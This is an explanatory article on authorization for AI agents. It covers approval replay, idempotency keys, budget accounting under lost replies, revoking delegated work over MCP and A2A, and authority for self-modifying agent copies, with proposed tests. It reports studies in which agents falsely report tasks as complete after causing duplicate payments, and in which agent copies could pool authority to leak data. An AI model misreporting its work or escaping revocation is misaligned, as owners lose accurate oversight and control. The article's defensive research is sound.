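Suppose a user approves one bank transfer of $500. An authorization service gives the agent a single-use token, and the bank makes the transfer, but the bank's reply never arrives. The agent can't tell whether the transfer succeeded, so it asks to make the same transfer again. The service issues another single-use token, and the bank sends a second $500.

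Each token worked only once, as intended, but the agent used the approval twice because the service tracked tokens, not approvals. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic replay. It can also happen when an agent restarts after a crash, or when two workers act on the same approval.

### Counting approvals instead of tokens

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues built, keeps a lasting record of each approval. Three things identify the approval:

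- **The action**, including the user, the operation, all its details and the account it affects.
- **The confirmation**, meaning the particular occasion on which the user said yes.
- **The number of uses**, which is usually one.

This identity doesn't include the token, the agent instance or the session. If an agent asks again after a lost reply, CapLease finds the existing record and returns it without adding another use. A user who wants to send $500 twice can confirm twice, which creates two records.

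Each permitted use goes through three states:

1. **Issued.** The approval is on record and no agent has claimed this use.
2. **Prepared.** An agent instance claims the use. CapLease makes this change atomically, so only one of several competing instances can succeed. It also creates an idempotency key, a label that stays the same across retries so that the receiver carries out the request only once.
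3. **Committed.** The bank returns a receipt with the same key, and CapLease marks the use as spent.

In the example, the lost reply leaves the transfer in the prepared state. The agent, or its replacement after a crash, sends the request again with the same key. The bank recognises the key and returns the result of the first transfer instead of making another. The user can withdraw the approval only while it is in the issued state, because after that the bank may already have the request.

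For an approval with *b* uses, Xu and colleagues prove that

effects ≤ prepared uses ≤ issued uses ≤ *b*.

CapLease uses its own records to enforce the limits on issued and prepared uses, but the limit on effects also depends on the bank. If the bank ignores the key, it may send the money twice even though CapLease prepared only one use. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with a receiver that carried out actions twice because it didn't recognise keys.

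### How CapLease performed

Xu and colleagues tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, in 10,152 runs. Agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58.0% after a lost reply, 46.0% after a timeout, 31.0% after an ambiguous result, and 24.0% after a delegation or restart. The overall rate depends on the mix of these cases, and every run had an uncertain outcome, so it doesn't show how often agents repeat requests in ordinary use. Repeating a request is sometimes right, because the first attempt may have failed.

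CapLease issued no new tokens for 4,036 repeated requests, while a service that tracked only tokens issued one for each. In another test, eight programs tried to use the same approval at once for each of 282 actions, and CapLease never let more than one succeed. The researchers also ran 12,000 schedules in which they killed and restarted the software at twelve different points. No spent approval became usable again and, as long as the receiver honoured the key, no action happened twice.

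An ordinary server ledger did as well as CapLease. It held the same records and made the same atomic changes, but gave the agent a reference to the record instead of a signed description of the approval. The protection therefore comes from the lasting record, and a company with a suitable database can have it without adopting a new kind of token. CapLease's signed description is mainly useful for showing the approval's limits to separate parts of a system.

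Both designs have to recognise when two requests mean the same thing, even if the agent words the second one differently. In tests on 324 pairs of equivalent requests, the software initially missed 13.9%. Rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%, and the software never treated different actions as the same in another 324 pairs.

CapLease added little delay, averaging 0.92 milliseconds for the whole sequence of steps, but its refusals can leave work unfinished. On 100 tasks that included an attack, agents safely completed 9 at first, 37 when refusals came with structured feedback, and 55 when agents used the stated reason to replan.

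### Why checking before a retry isn't enough

An agent could instead check the account and resend the transfer only if it didn't go through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this kind of recovery in 25,930 runs with nine recent models and simulated services.

When an action had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. But when the original request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56% of runs. The agent checked, found nothing, and sent a second request before the original arrived.

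Li proves that checking alone can't rule out duplicate actions. Suppose an agent always finishes its task within time *T* when its original request has vanished, and a completed action takes up to λ to become visible. If the original request instead takes effect more than *T* + λ after the timeout, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen before resending a vanished request. It therefore resends the request, and the action happens twice.

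Waiting longer helps only if the service has a known maximum delay. In one of Li's experiments, the original request always took effect after 90 seconds. In another, the delay varied from 40 seconds to 2 hours. The table gives the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once:

| Method | Delay of 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average simulated time with varying delays |
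|---|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Accept keys for every action | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Waiting worked even better than keys, as the agents used them, when the delay was short and known, but keys worked better and took much less time when the delay was unpredictable.

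Being able to look up an action's result can even make agents more likely to repeat the action. Agents repeated 28% to 31% of actions whose results they could look up, compared with 13% of those whose results they couldn't. They tended to trust a lookup that didn't yet include the delayed request. If they had no way to check, they usually asked a person, who could find out what had happened.

Some software retries failed requests automatically, before the model receives an error. In Li's tests, automatic retries reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. The owner may not hear about the duplicates. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported that the task was complete.

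### Keeping the same key

Offering keys for every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4% in Li's tests. When agents sent a delayed request again with its original key, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate. The duplicates among delayed requests came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had changed the key for the retry. Adding a key only to the retry doesn't prevent a duplicate, because the service has no earlier key to match it with.

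Developers also have to choose what goes into the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a time period. The software has to store this key and reuse it, because the key will change if another worker with a different identity recomputes it, or if a restarted agent recomputes it in a later time period. Two intentional payments of the same amount in one period could also get the same key, and the service would carry out only one. CapLease avoids both problems by deriving the key from the record of the user's approval.

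Letting the model choose the key adds another risk. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models the correct key for a timed-out request and sometimes also showed them an unrelated key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the unrelated key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The models ran with reasoning turned off and the label was deliberately misleading, so these results don't estimate everyday error rates. Still, ordinary software can attach a stored key without interpreting labels.

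Idempotency keys also expire. The services in Liu and colleagues' tests guaranteed that a key would be kept for 24 hours. After that, resending a request is safe only if the service can show that the original never took effect and never will.

### How a grant of two payments led to three

Keys stop a service from carrying out the same request twice, but they don't stop two different requests from using the same money. Zhu and Wang show how this can happen when software returns unused budget after a timeout. With two of the purchasing workers, their example goes like this:

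1. The manager's grant allows two payments. The controller, the software that divides up the work, allocates one to the chair worker and one to the desk worker.
2. The chair worker makes its payment.
3. The desk worker sends its payment request, but no reply arrives.
4. The controller assumes that the desk worker has failed and returns its payment to the shared budget.
5. The chair worker uses the returned payment to buy something else.
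6. The desk worker's original payment goes through.

The grant allowed two payments, but the workers made three. Idempotency keys wouldn't have prevented this, because each payment was a separate request with its own key.

The mistake is in step 4. When the timeout expires, the provider may never have received the request, or it may have made the payment but its reply is late. The controller has received the same messages either way, so a rule that returns the money in one case also returns it in the other. Extending the timeout from 30 seconds to 10 minutes makes the error less likely, but a payment can still go through after 11 minutes. Zhu and Wang assume a network in which a message can take any length of time, so no timeout is long enough. A provider that guaranteed to finish or reject every request within a fixed time would remove the problem.

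### Following one payment through the budget

Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep the money charged to the budget until the controller has proof of what happened. At every moment, each unit of the budget is in exactly one of six states:

*A* + *T* + *R* + *Q* + *C* + *F* = *B*

The amount granted (*B*) always equals the sum of the amounts available (*A*), in transit between workers (*T*), reserved (*R*), quarantined (*Q*), committed (*C*) and forfeited (*F*). If a budget covers both dollars and calls to a service, this equation applies to each separately.

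The table shows the same two payments under this rule. It has no in-transit column because nothing is in transit once the workers have their shares.

| Event | Available | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed | Forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both workers have their shares | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The chair worker's payment succeeds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The desk worker prepares its request | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
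| The software clears the request for sending | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The timeout passes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Outcome 1:** a receipt arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Outcome 2:** the provider proves the payment can't happen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Outcome 3:** the owner stops waiting for an answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The timeout can prompt the software to ask the provider what happened, but it doesn't move any money. In Outcome 1, any part of the reservation that the payment didn't use becomes available again. Outcome 2 requires the provider to confirm that it never accepted the request and to set up a fence, a rule to refuse the request if it arrives later. In Outcome 3, the payment stays forfeited even if the owner later learns that it went through.

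The software records the move to quarantine before it sends the request. If it crashes between the two steps, the money stays in quarantine although the provider never received anything. The reverse order would be worse, because a crash could then leave a real payment that the budget didn't cover. Keeping the reserved and quarantined states separate also lets the software release a reserved amount after a crash without asking anyone, because it never cleared that request for sending.

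The equation alone would not have caught the earlier mistake. After the refund, the controller's record showed one payment committed and one available. After the chair worker's next purchase, it showed two committed. The total was correct throughout, but the desk worker's payment was missing from the record. Zhu and Wang therefore add a second rule, that a separate part of the budget must cover each real payment. They count confirmed payments at their actual cost and uncertain ones at the most they could cost. The total then cannot exceed the grant, provided the system can enforce that maximum for each payment.

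### Moving budget when messages fail

Messages can also get lost when one worker gives part of its budget to another. As with movable escrow, the giver deducts the amount before the receiver can use it, and the money counts as in transit in between. If no confirmation arrives, the giver resends the transfer under the same number, and the receiver adds the money only once. A shared record marks each transfer as either accepted or cancelled, and that mark can't change later. If a network failure separates the workers before the transfer is accepted or cancelled, the money stays in transit.

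### The cost of not knowing the outcome

This protection can leave much of a budget unusable. Suppose the purchasing agent has $500 and gets no reply to a $200 order. The workers can spend only the other $300 until the supplier confirms the outcome. If the supplier can't find out what happened, the $200 stays in quarantine or the owner forfeits it, even though the supplier may never have charged it.

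By forfeiting, the company loses permission to spend $200, though the money may still be in its bank account. The manager could issue a new $200 grant so that work can continue. But if the original order then went through, total spending could reach $700, so the manager has to accept that risk knowingly.

A faulty or malicious worker could tie up money by sending requests whose outcomes remain unknown. Zhu and Wang recommend limiting how much each worker can reserve. They also suggest using providers that can answer queries about earlier requests, especially for large payments. The system can also work with providers that only send receipts, but a lost receipt may leave the money unavailable forever.

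### What the researchers proved and what they ran

Zhu and Wang proved by hand that their rules preserve the budget through crashes, repeated messages, late payments and network splits. The proofs concern an abstract model and depend on nine assumptions, including that every payment goes through a gateway that recognises keys and that the provider's receipts are correct. To apply the proofs to a real program, its developers would have to show that each of its operations follows the model.

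The researchers used model checking, in which a program explores every possible sequence of events, on small versions of the design. One version, with two units of budget and two workers, had 16,592 distinct states, none of which broke the rules. When they allowed refunds after a timeout, the program soon found the failure. This model allowed each unit only one location, so it couldn't test whether a unit might end up in two places. The researchers tested that with a separate 21-state model and found no such error in the correct design.

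The evidence also includes ten test cases run with two programs that kept their records in separate databases. Programs were killed nine times at critical moments, and a separate checker found no violations. The checker did detect the overspending when timeout refunds were deliberately added. The tests didn't involve a language model, a real payment provider or moving budget between databases, so the evidence for moving budget comes from the proofs and the small models.

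Zhu and Wang are affiliated with Accentrust, which develops software for governing agents. They published the proofs but not the code, so other researchers can't yet repeat the tests.

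## Delegated work that continues after authority ends

Work that an agent has passed to others can continue after the task is cancelled and the agent's access is revoked. Suppose the office manager decides that the new colleague won't need a desk. By then, the desk worker has reserved one with the supplier and sent a message asking a remote ordering agent to turn the reservation into an order. The manager's software cancels the task and receives confirmation, revokes the desk worker's token, and verifies that the worker's process has ended. A minute later, the ordering agent takes the message from its queue and buys the desk.

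In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) use a case like this to show that three reports of stopping can all be true without proving that the work has stopped, because none of them covers a message that another system has already accepted.

### What each signal proves

Cancelling a task is a request for the worker to stop, while revoking a permission removes the worker's right to do the task. Either can happen without the other. A worker that ignores a cancellation still has a valid permission, and a worker that has lost its permission can keep working until a service refuses one of its requests. The table adapts Zhu and Wang's comparison.

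| Signal | What it proves | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The remote system confirms the cancellation | It accepted the request to cancel, or tried to act on it | Sub-tasks, prepared orders and forwarded messages go ahead |
| The process ends | One program on one machine has stopped | Work continues in remote tasks, queues and timers |
| The issuer revokes the token | The issuer no longer honours that token | Services act on tokens derived from it, on saved approvals, or on requests they have already accepted |
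| One provider reports no open work | Nothing is outstanding at that provider | A message from another provider arrives later |

Revoking the token in the example did not stop the order because the ordering agent completed it with its own credential. The desk worker had used the token to reserve the desk.

### What MCP and A2A promise about cancellation

Agents often start remote work through a shared protocol like MCP, the standard for linking agents to tools. Its Tasks extension is for jobs that take too long for an immediate reply, such as converting a video or moving a database. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, presents Tasks as part of the 28 July 2026 specification.

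Under the June draft of Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a server must acknowledge a request to cancel but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as working after the acknowledgement, and it may finish normally. The client may delete all its information about the task as soon as it has sent the request, but then it can't check later whether the work went ahead. Zhu and Wang describe the July version in similar terms.

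The core specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2026) treats closing the response stream as cancelling an ordinary MCP request over the web. But a task can outlive the connection, so the client has to cancel it explicitly. The MCP library for C# then passes the cancellation signal to the tool, but it's up to the tool to respond.

A2A is a protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another. According to the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a remote agent that is asked to cancel a task will try, but "success is not guaranteed", because the task may have already finished or the agent may not support cancelling at that stage. If the task has finished, the caller gets an error (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

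The caller can see only the task's states, not the remote agent's tools, memory or plans. If the remote agent has handed part of the job to a third agent, the caller may never find out. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for cancelling A2A tasks, tells developers to expect no further updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation. The caller would then hear nothing, whether or not the work had stopped.

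These rules are sensible within their scope, since a remote service can't promise to stop a payment that has already left it. But treating the acknowledgement as proof that the work has stopped is dangerous. According to Zhu and Wang, earlier researchers studying agent frameworks saw actions take effect after a reported cancellation.

A company that runs the model itself needs less cooperation to stop delegated work. Under rules eWeek reported in August in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process if its teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

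Halting an agent doesn't cancel an order it has already sent, and a script it started earlier may keep running without further model output.

### When two people have authorized the same worker

Suppose the head of IT has also authorized the ordering agent to buy a laptop. If the system cut off the ordering agent and everything below it when the office manager withdrew authorization, the laptop order would fail even though the head of IT had not withdrawn theirs.

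If the system instead leaves the ordering agent alone, the agent still has the message about the desk and a valid permission from the head of IT. A supplier that checks only whether the agent is authorized will accept the desk order. The office manager's withdrawn authority would then still have effect through the head of IT's grant, which Zhu and Wang call laundering.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out which agents should lose their permission. They treat each delegation as a link in a graph. The people or services that first give permission are the roots, and an agent is authorized as long as at least one unbroken path of links leads to it from a root. The owner withdraws a link, not an agent. If *G* is the graph and *e* the withdrawn link, the agents that should lose authority are

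reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

which means all the agents that a root could reach before the withdrawal and can't reach after it. A program can find them by tracing the graph twice, once with the link and once without.

In the example, withdrawing the office manager's link to the ordering agent removes no agents, because the path from the head of IT remains. If the head of IT had never authorized the ordering agent, the same withdrawal would remove that agent and any others that depended on it, including agents at other companies.

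One common way to revoke a delegation is to cut off every agent below the revoked link, but this interrupts valid work by agents that somebody else still authorizes. Another is to cut off only the agents in one's own organization, which leaves agents elsewhere active after they have lost their last path of authorization.

### How VERA performed

The researchers built 25 test cases in LangGraph, a framework for combining agents, and ran each 20 times. In 13 cases, at least one agent received work from several others, and in 8 the sharing crossed organizational boundaries. The researchers then replayed 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single link, against the recorded delegations.

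Cutting off everything below the link was correct for 35.7% of the withdrawals. Stopping at the organization's boundary was correct for 49.0%, but it missed at least one agent in each of the 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached another organization. In the 320 cases where a shared agent still had another valid path, VERA always kept the agent, while cutting off everything below the link always removed it.

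VERA was right in all 1,960 cases, but this was almost guaranteed because its own rule defined the right answer. The error rates of the other methods are more informative, though they depend on workflows the researchers designed. The 20 runs of each case were deterministic repeats, so the 320 cases amount to about 16 different ones.

A search of 28 applications built by other developers suggests that sharing is common. Of the 47 agent graphs the researchers extracted, 31 had a step reachable from several others. These graphs show how control can pass between steps, which isn't always a delegation of authority.

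Withdrawing several links at once can fail if the system evaluates each withdrawal separately. Suppose the office manager and the head of IT both withdraw authority from the ordering agent at the same moment. For each withdrawal, the system finds that the other person's path remains, so it removes no agents. The ordering agent then keeps working with no authority.

When two links are removed together, the system has to remove both before tracing the graph once to find the affected agents. Calculating the effect of each removal separately repeats the mistake the purchasing workers made when each read the same $500 balance. In nearly 40,000 random batches of two to four links, combining separate calculations missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

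Other organizations may have to check a withdrawal without trusting its sender. With VERA, the delegating side signs each link, and the receiving side signs a complete list of the links it has accepted. A sender therefore can't make an agent appear to have lost its authority by leaving out a link that still supports it. The test software rejected all 260 such attempts in the LangGraph cases. Checking a proof took about 46 milliseconds for a graph of 200 agents and 464 milliseconds for one of 2,000, but a service does this once per withdrawal, not for every call.

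The rule assumes that any one valid path is enough. If a company requires both managers to approve, one withdrawal should stop the ordering agent, and the formula would have to change. VERA also does not specify how news of a withdrawal reaches each service, which can take many minutes, as the deleted Google keys showed. And it determines only who may continue from now on, so it does not remove the message about the desk from the queue.

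*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) covers a related case, in which an attacker takes control of an agent after it has delegated work. Nobody has withdrawn any authority, and the agents below the compromised one still hold valid credentials. The design restricts the affected branch of the work without restricting unrelated branches. It can also restrict agents higher up if one below them has read malicious content. The paper supports the design with worked examples, not experiments.

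### Retiring one generation of authority

Zhu and Wang's protocol deals with both the queued message and the shared worker. Its aim is what they call root-scoped authorization quiescence. In this state, a withdrawn grant can no longer produce any effect at the services the protocol covers, and there is a record of every relevant effect that got through before those services closed. The protocol has five parts:

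1. **Retire the generation.** Every grant has a generation number. When the owner withdraws the grant, a central ledger marks the current generation as retired, say generation 1. In the same atomic step, it fixes the list of services to close and the list of messages already sent under generation 1. From then on, nobody can issue or widen a permission under that generation.
2. **Set a fence at each enforcement point.** Each service learns of the withdrawal and installs a lasting rule to refuse every request made under generation 1.
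3. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message on the list has its own number. It must end in one of three ways: a listed system accepts it, a fence refuses it, or it expires under a deadline that the receiver enforces.
4. **Move shared work to an independent grant.** Work that another grant also covers can continue under that grant, but only after an explicit change.
5. **Give an answer.** The protocol reports "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown".

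The first part prevents new permissions but doesn't stop the desk on its own, because the ordering agent already has its instructions and the supplier will accept the order until the fence is in place. The services can't all install their fences at the same instant, so each one records its fence and the requests it accepts in a single ordered log. After the fence, it issues receipts for requests it had already accepted and refuses any that come later. This avoids comparing clocks at different companies.

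The third part of the protocol checks for messages still in transit. The desk worker's system reports that it has no open work because it has just sent its message. The ordering agent's system reports the same because the message hasn't arrived yet. Both reports are true, but the order can still go ahead. The protocol matches messages by their individual numbers rather than just counting them, since one lost message and one duplicate would leave the totals equal.

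The fourth part applies to work that has been running under the withdrawn grant. Suppose the ordering agent has been comparing prices for the whole office under the office manager's grant, and the head of IT has authorized the same comparison. The work may continue if the head of IT's grant is current and sufficient by itself. The system switches the work to that grant in one atomic step, which can't change the task or expand its permissions. If the comparison had needed both people's permission, it would have to stop. Agents further down don't switch automatically when the agent above them does.

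The desk example might then go like this:

| Time | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The manager withdraws the grant. The ledger retires generation 1 and lists the message to the ordering agent. | Not stopped |
| 10:00:02 | The supplier hasn't heard yet and accepts the chair worker's order. | Not stopped |
| 10:00:03 | The supplier installs its fence and issues a receipt for the chair. | Not stopped |
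| 10:01:00 | The ordering agent sends the desk order under generation 1. The supplier refuses it. | Stopped, once every listed service has confirmed that nothing is open |

The chair order still goes through during the two-second revocation lag. The protocol can't remove that lag, but it shows the manager exactly what the company bought in that time. The protocol also depends on each order naming the grant it relies on. If the ordering agent could present the head of IT's grant for the desk, the fence would not match the order to the office manager.

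### Why the answer is sometimes "unknown"

The protocol returns "not stopped" if it finds a message or task that is still open, even if other information is missing. It returns "unknown" if it finds no open item but a service hasn't reported or two reports conflict. It never changes either answer to "stopped" merely because time has passed.

For some services, it is impossible to tell reliably whether delegated work has stopped. Suppose a remote agent won't list its open work and can't install a fence to block later actions. It looks the same from outside whether it has nothing left to do or has a delayed instruction to place an order tomorrow. Zhu and Wang prove that any method that sometimes answers "stopped" here will be wrong when the order is pending, while a method that never does will fail to recognize that the work has finished.

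This is a serious restriction for A2A, which hides a remote agent's inner workings by design. The remote agent's operator would have to offer more than the protocol requires before the owner could get a "stopped" report. Until then, a supplier with a fence will still refuse a late desk order from the remote agent, but the owner can't rule out effects elsewhere.

The answer "stopped" means only that generation 1 can't cause anything new at the listed services. The ordering agent may still be busy with the laptop, and the company still has to return the chair if it doesn't want it.

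Zhu and Wang prove that "stopped" is never wrong if nine assumptions hold. The hardest to meet in practice is probably that the list covers every service, queue and route through which the withdrawn grant could have an effect. Forgetting one scheduled job would violate that assumption. Reaching "stopped" at all requires further assumptions, including that every service eventually responds. If one is permanently unreachable, the owner may never get more than "unknown".

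### Seventeen small tests

The tests ran on one program with its own ledger and a separate worker process. They involved no outside provider, and the effects were harmless records in a file. Seven of the 17 cases compared ways of stopping a late effect:

| What the software did | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled the task and retired the generation | 1 | Accepted |
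| Cancelled the task, retired the generation and set a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| Set a fence, then restarted or used a program with an old copy of the ledger | 2 | Refused in both |

In the first three rows, the worker confirmed the cancellation and then sent an effect it had already scheduled. The rows differ only in what the software did after the worker scheduled the effect, so comparing them shows that the fence was the part that stopped it.

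The other ten cases covered the remaining rules. The protocol returned "unknown" in the two cases with missing evidence, and it let shared work continue under an independent grant in the one case that tested this. All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified.

These tests have one or two cases for each rule and confirm that the program does what its designers intended. They don't show how the protocol would perform with real MCP or A2A services, how long it would take to reach an answer, or how often that answer would be "unknown".

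### Copies, replacements and rollbacks of an agent

The agents discussed so far stay the same program throughout, but some agents can change their own code, test the new version and put it into service. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) examines what should happen to the original agent's authority when an agent does this.

In the main example, an agent is allowed to spend 100 units and run one copy at a time. It produces two modified copies of itself. A reviewer checks each copy separately, finds the changes harmless, and gives it the same grant as the original. Together, the two copies can now spend 200 units and run at the same time, even though each decision was acceptable on its own.

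The danger extends beyond money to confidential data. One version may keep the right to read the data while the other keeps the right to send messages outside the company. If they cooperate, they can send the data out, which nobody authorized.

Zhu and Wang's rules treat every new version as a new holder of authority, even if its code is identical to an earlier one:

- **Replacement.** The system fences the old version and activates the new one in a single atomic step. If it did this in two steps and crashed in between, both versions could be active.
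- **Copying.** The new versions divide whatever the old one hasn't spent. If it has spent 30 of its 100 units, two successors might get 40 and 30.
- **Rollback.** Restoring an earlier program doesn't restore its budget. If the successor with 40 units spends 10 and the owner then goes back to the original code, the restored version can have at most 30.
- **Withdrawal.** If the owner withdraws an ancestor's authority, every descendant that depends on it loses its own. A copy that was offline at the time finds out when it next tries to act.

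When the authority behind delegated work is withdrawn, a descendant agent can continue that work only if an independent source gives it a new grant. An agent also can't use reviewers it controls to approve its own successor.

The rollback rule matters for ordinary agents too. Many systems save an agent's state so the agent can resume after a crash. If the saved state includes the remaining budget or a valid token, restoring it could bring back money the agent has since spent or a permission the owner has since withdrawn. Keeping the budget and permissions in a ledger outside the agent avoids this.

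The evidence is again small in scale. The software made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, which the researchers ran through two interfaces. They also stopped it at 16 points to simulate crashes and tried 32 orderings of competing requests, and all these runs passed. They then applied the rules to one modified agent from each of two public projects, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine (a research system that rewrites its own code). In both, the new version took over after a restart and the system refused requests from the old one.

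## What the cases have in common, and requirements that can be tested

The table compares ten cases, beginning with the DynamoDB outage. The faults look unrelated, and include a deleted key that still works, an overspent budget and a desk bought after the manager cancelled the purchase.

| Case | What was copied | Who could change the original | Where the last check took place | What limited the harm, or could have | Evidence |
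|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB outage | The finding that a plan was the newest | Two similar programs | In the program, before it began writing | Repair by hand | Incident |
| Zanzibar | Permission lists, in over 30 locations | Whoever manages the sharing | At a nearby permission server | Zookies for new content, a general limit on staleness for the rest | Measurement of speed, not of leaks |
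| Deleted Google keys | The key's status, on many servers | The key's owner | At whichever server received the request | Only the end of the delay, after up to 23 minutes | Measurement, simulation |
| Shared logins | A refresh token, in each session | Any session that renewed first | At the authorization server | A new login | Bug reports |
| Records and web pages | A price or record, in the model's context | Sellers, colleagues, other agents | In the agent, before it wrote or clicked | A version check or conditional write at the service | Measurement with staged changes |
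| Withdrawn approvals | An approval the agent had read | The approver | In the agent's software | A final check against a short reservation | Advisories, measurement, proof |
| Rules in an agent's memory | An old policy | The organization | In the model | A filter that removed revoked rules | Measurement |
| Shared budgets | The balance each worker read | The other workers | In each worker, before its call | A reservation in one ledger | Incidents (mostly single agents), measurement, proof |
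| Lost replies | A belief that a payment had failed | The payment provider | In the agent or controller, before the retry | Stored keys, and money held until the outcome was known | Simulation, proof |
| Cancelled work | An instruction in a queue | The manager | At the remote agent | A fence at the supplier | Small tests, proof |

In each case, a program made a decision using a copy, and the decision took effect later, often on another machine, after the original had changed. Most of these programs had read their copy correctly, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped. Zhou and Zhang add that checking only the call that starts a piece of work isn't enough. A delegate may still be working after its parent changes its plan, and a cached result can outlast the agent's access to its source.

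Some faults don't fit this pattern, because fresher data would not have fixed them. Most of the advisories about agent products concerned approvals that had never covered what the agent did, and the teams that Heng showed a live count probably overspent mainly because they ignored it.

### Rechecking, reserving and tracking down

The cases need different fixes. A service can recheck a price or an approval at the commit point, because the current value is recorded somewhere.

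Rechecking doesn't protect a shared balance, so the system has to reserve the money for each purchase beforehand.

Once an agent has sent an instruction to another system, the owner has to find out where it went, or block it everywhere it could take effect. Computer scientists have long studied a similar problem, distributed termination detection, which involves determining when every process is idle and no message is still on its way. Zhu and Wang explain that this isn't enough for a withdrawn grant, because a process may rightly stay busy under somebody else's grant, and every process may be idle while a scheduled job waits to place an order tomorrow.

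A single purchase can need all three repairs, because the chair's price can change, its cost comes out of a shared budget, and the order may wait in a queue.

### Eight requirements

The following requirements are a synthesis of the ten cases. No standards body has adopted them as a set, and the pass marks are proposals.

| Requirement | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| **A stated maximum revocation lag** | Run as many agents as the grant allows, at full speed and from every region, then withdraw the grant. | No effect after the stated maximum |
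| **A check at least as new as the content** | Remove an agent's access, change the document, and have the agent open it through a server with old permission data. | The agent never receives the new content |
| **No effect after a late withdrawal** | Pause the software between its check and the commit, withdraw the approval, and let the software continue. | No effect, or none after the stated expiry if the services use reservations |
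| **Spending within the limit** | Crash the workers and the ledger at each step, drop replies and delay payments. | Confirmed payments plus the most that uncertain ones could cost never exceed the limit |
| **One effect per confirmation** | Approve one action, lose the reply, restart the agent, and have a second instance retry in different words. | At most one effect, but two if the user confirms twice |
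| **Safe simultaneous renewal** | Have all sessions renew a shared login at once, then twice more. In a separate trial, replay an old refresh token after any grace period. | Every session still works, and the replayed token gets nothing |
| **An "unknown" answer when nobody can show that work has stopped** | Disconnect one service or hide one message, then ask whether the work has stopped. | Never "stopped" while evidence is missing, but "stopped" once it is complete |
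| **Independent grants left intact** | Have two people authorize one agent. Withdraw one grant, and in another trial withdraw both at once. | Work under the remaining grant continues, and nothing continues when both are gone |

A service that refused every request would pass most of these tests. Testers should therefore also report the share of valid requests that succeeded under the same load.

Testers should take the results from the enforcement point, because Li found that agents often report success after causing a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations cover the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as what the agents did. If every agent happens to stop after a permission is withdrawn, the revocation lag looks like zero even if the old credential still works, so testers should keep sending requests with it.

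The tests also have to run agents in parallel. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that tracks budgets and past actions so that it can reject forbidden combinations. Its guarantee assumes that it decides on requests one at a time, and a test with a single agent can't show whether the software does so.

Under the first requirement, the owner sets the maximum lag, which they can calculate from the harm they would accept. If *n* agents each send *r* requests a second, up to *n* × *r* × *L* effects can follow a withdrawal with a lag of *L* seconds. For 20 agents that each place an order every five seconds, that is up to 4*L* orders. An owner who would tolerate ten late orders needs a lag of at most 2.5 seconds, which is shorter than the 4 seconds a deleted AWS key kept working.

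### One test worked out in full

This plan tests the spending limit and the revocation lag for a group of purchasing agents. The operator has stated a maximum lag of 2 seconds.

| | Spending trials | Withdrawal trials |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 20 scripted instances in separate processes, sharing one grant | The same |
| Call rate | One $20 order per agent every 5 seconds, or 4 a second in all | The same |
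| Limit | $1,000, enough for 50 orders | $1 million, so that the money can't run out |
| Injected faults | The supplier's reply is lost for 10% of orders. Another 5% of orders arrive up to 2 minutes late. Two agents and the ledger crash and restart. | The owner withdraws the grant at a random moment. One of the supplier's servers receives no updates for the next 30 seconds. |
| Length | 3 minutes | 1 minute after the withdrawal, and 30 minutes in ten of the trials |
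| Number of trials | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Pass mark | Confirmed and uncertain spending never exceeds $1,000, and no confirmation produces two orders | The supplier accepts no order more than 2 seconds after the withdrawal |

The withdrawal trials need a high limit because a low one would hide a long lag. With a $1,000 limit, the agents would run out of money about 12.5 seconds after starting. The supplier would then refuse their orders even if the withdrawal had not taken effect, so a lag of 16 minutes could look like one of a few seconds. The 30-minute trials are included because some of Google's servers accepted deleted keys long after others had refused them.

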